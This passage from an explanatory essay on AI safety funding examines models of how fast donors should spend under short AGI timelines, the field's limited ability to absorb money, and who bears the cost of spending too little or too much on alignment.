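Donors were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year at the time, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should spend more. The best spending rate is higher when timelines are shorter, because savings have less time to grow and money still in the bank when AGI arrives can no longer help. If the problem is hard and AGI is a long way off, a funder can do better by saving until it can spend at the level where extra money helps most.

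With their starting capital of $4 billion, these rates imply budgets of $200 million to $1.4 billion a year. Research would get only about half, since the model splits the money fairly evenly between research and influence. Under the model's assumptions, ten times the capital would roughly double its measure of success, a discounted probability, from 0.32 to 0.67.

The assumptions in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* are mostly guesses. The model has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook admitted to spending as little as five minutes on some of them. The $4 billion was about an eighth of the wealth the model assumed effective altruism had, but more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and vanished the following month. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the heaviest spending came after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether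 this discredited the model. Spending can peak that late because donors' wealth grows faster than the chance of AGI arriving later declines.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* put the best spending rate much lower, at or below 5 per cent a year even with short timelines. It described its own model as wrong, though possibly still useful. A funder who expected AGI soon could therefore find a model to support spending either 5 per cent or 35 per cent.

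The case for spending quickly has grown stronger since Cook and Corlouer published their model. If AGI arrives in 2030, it was eight years away then and is less than four years away now. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that wants to spend all its money within three years has to spend a third of it each year. Coefficient's planned $1 billion for 2026 would suit a fund of $2.9 billion at an annual spending rate of 35 per cent, or one of $20 billion at 5 per cent.

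But the model doesn't show that the field can use the money that quickly. Cook and Corlouer held the returns to spending constant over time, and acknowledged that real funders lack both large projects worth funding and people to vet projects. If a tenth of the Anthropic founders' $112 billion pledge went to AI safety and funders spent 35 per cent of that in a year, they would spend $3.9 billion, more than the field's payroll would reach after five years of growth at 37 per cent.

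Short timelines also change which projects are worth funding. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of detailed plans for using existing techniques, which are most valuable if little time remains. Building an AI safety community in China takes longer and is worth more if AGI comes later. A funder who expects AGI within three years has little reason to pay for a five-year doctorate, but may have good reason to buy more compute for researchers who are already productive. Some slow projects still need to start early, because a funder who waits to learn that AGI is far away will have lost years when researchers could have been training.

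### Who bears the cost of a mistake

If society spends too little and AI causes a catastrophe, nearly everyone bears the cost, including people who never used AI or had any say in its development. A company's shareholders would lose only what they own, but they get most of the profits from moving quickly. Governments have a similar incentive to leave the work to others. Chevalier found that almost all spending on asteroid defence comes from the United States and Europe, although an impact could harm people anywhere. She warned that if one country restricted AI to make it safer, another might take more risks to gain an economic advantage.

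Who bears the cost of spending too much on alignment depends on where the money comes from. If the US government raised 1 per cent of GDP through taxes, that would take about $900 a year per American. When a donor wastes money, people who would have benefited from another cause lose out. Based on the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate of what bed nets cost, spending $1 billion on useless alignment research could mean at least 200 million fewer nets, if charities could have distributed that many. Jones has suggested taxing the processors used for AI to pay for safety research, which would put more of the cost on AI companies and their customers.

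A lab that gives more computing to safety research has to take it from customers or capability research. Gan's model measures both options by the services customers lose, starting from a scenario with a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI. If customers gave up 11.5 per cent of their services during the dangerous period, and the lab did much of the extra safety work early, the chance would fall to 51 per cent. Taking computing from capability research as well barely improved on that. But if the lab can't easily switch its research computers to serving customers afterwards, customers lose less when better models are delayed, and capability research should then give up some computing too. The probabilities come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgements, not from evidence about how well safety research works.

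Recovering from a badly spent budget is much easier than recovering from losing control of AI, so funders have good reason to accept a lot of waste and to back projects that will probably fail. They have much less reason to accept projects that might damage the field or speed up dangerous AI. If funders can't spend the next billion dollars well on alignment research, the same risk of catastrophe is a reason to spend it on security or policy instead, or to save it for researchers still in training.
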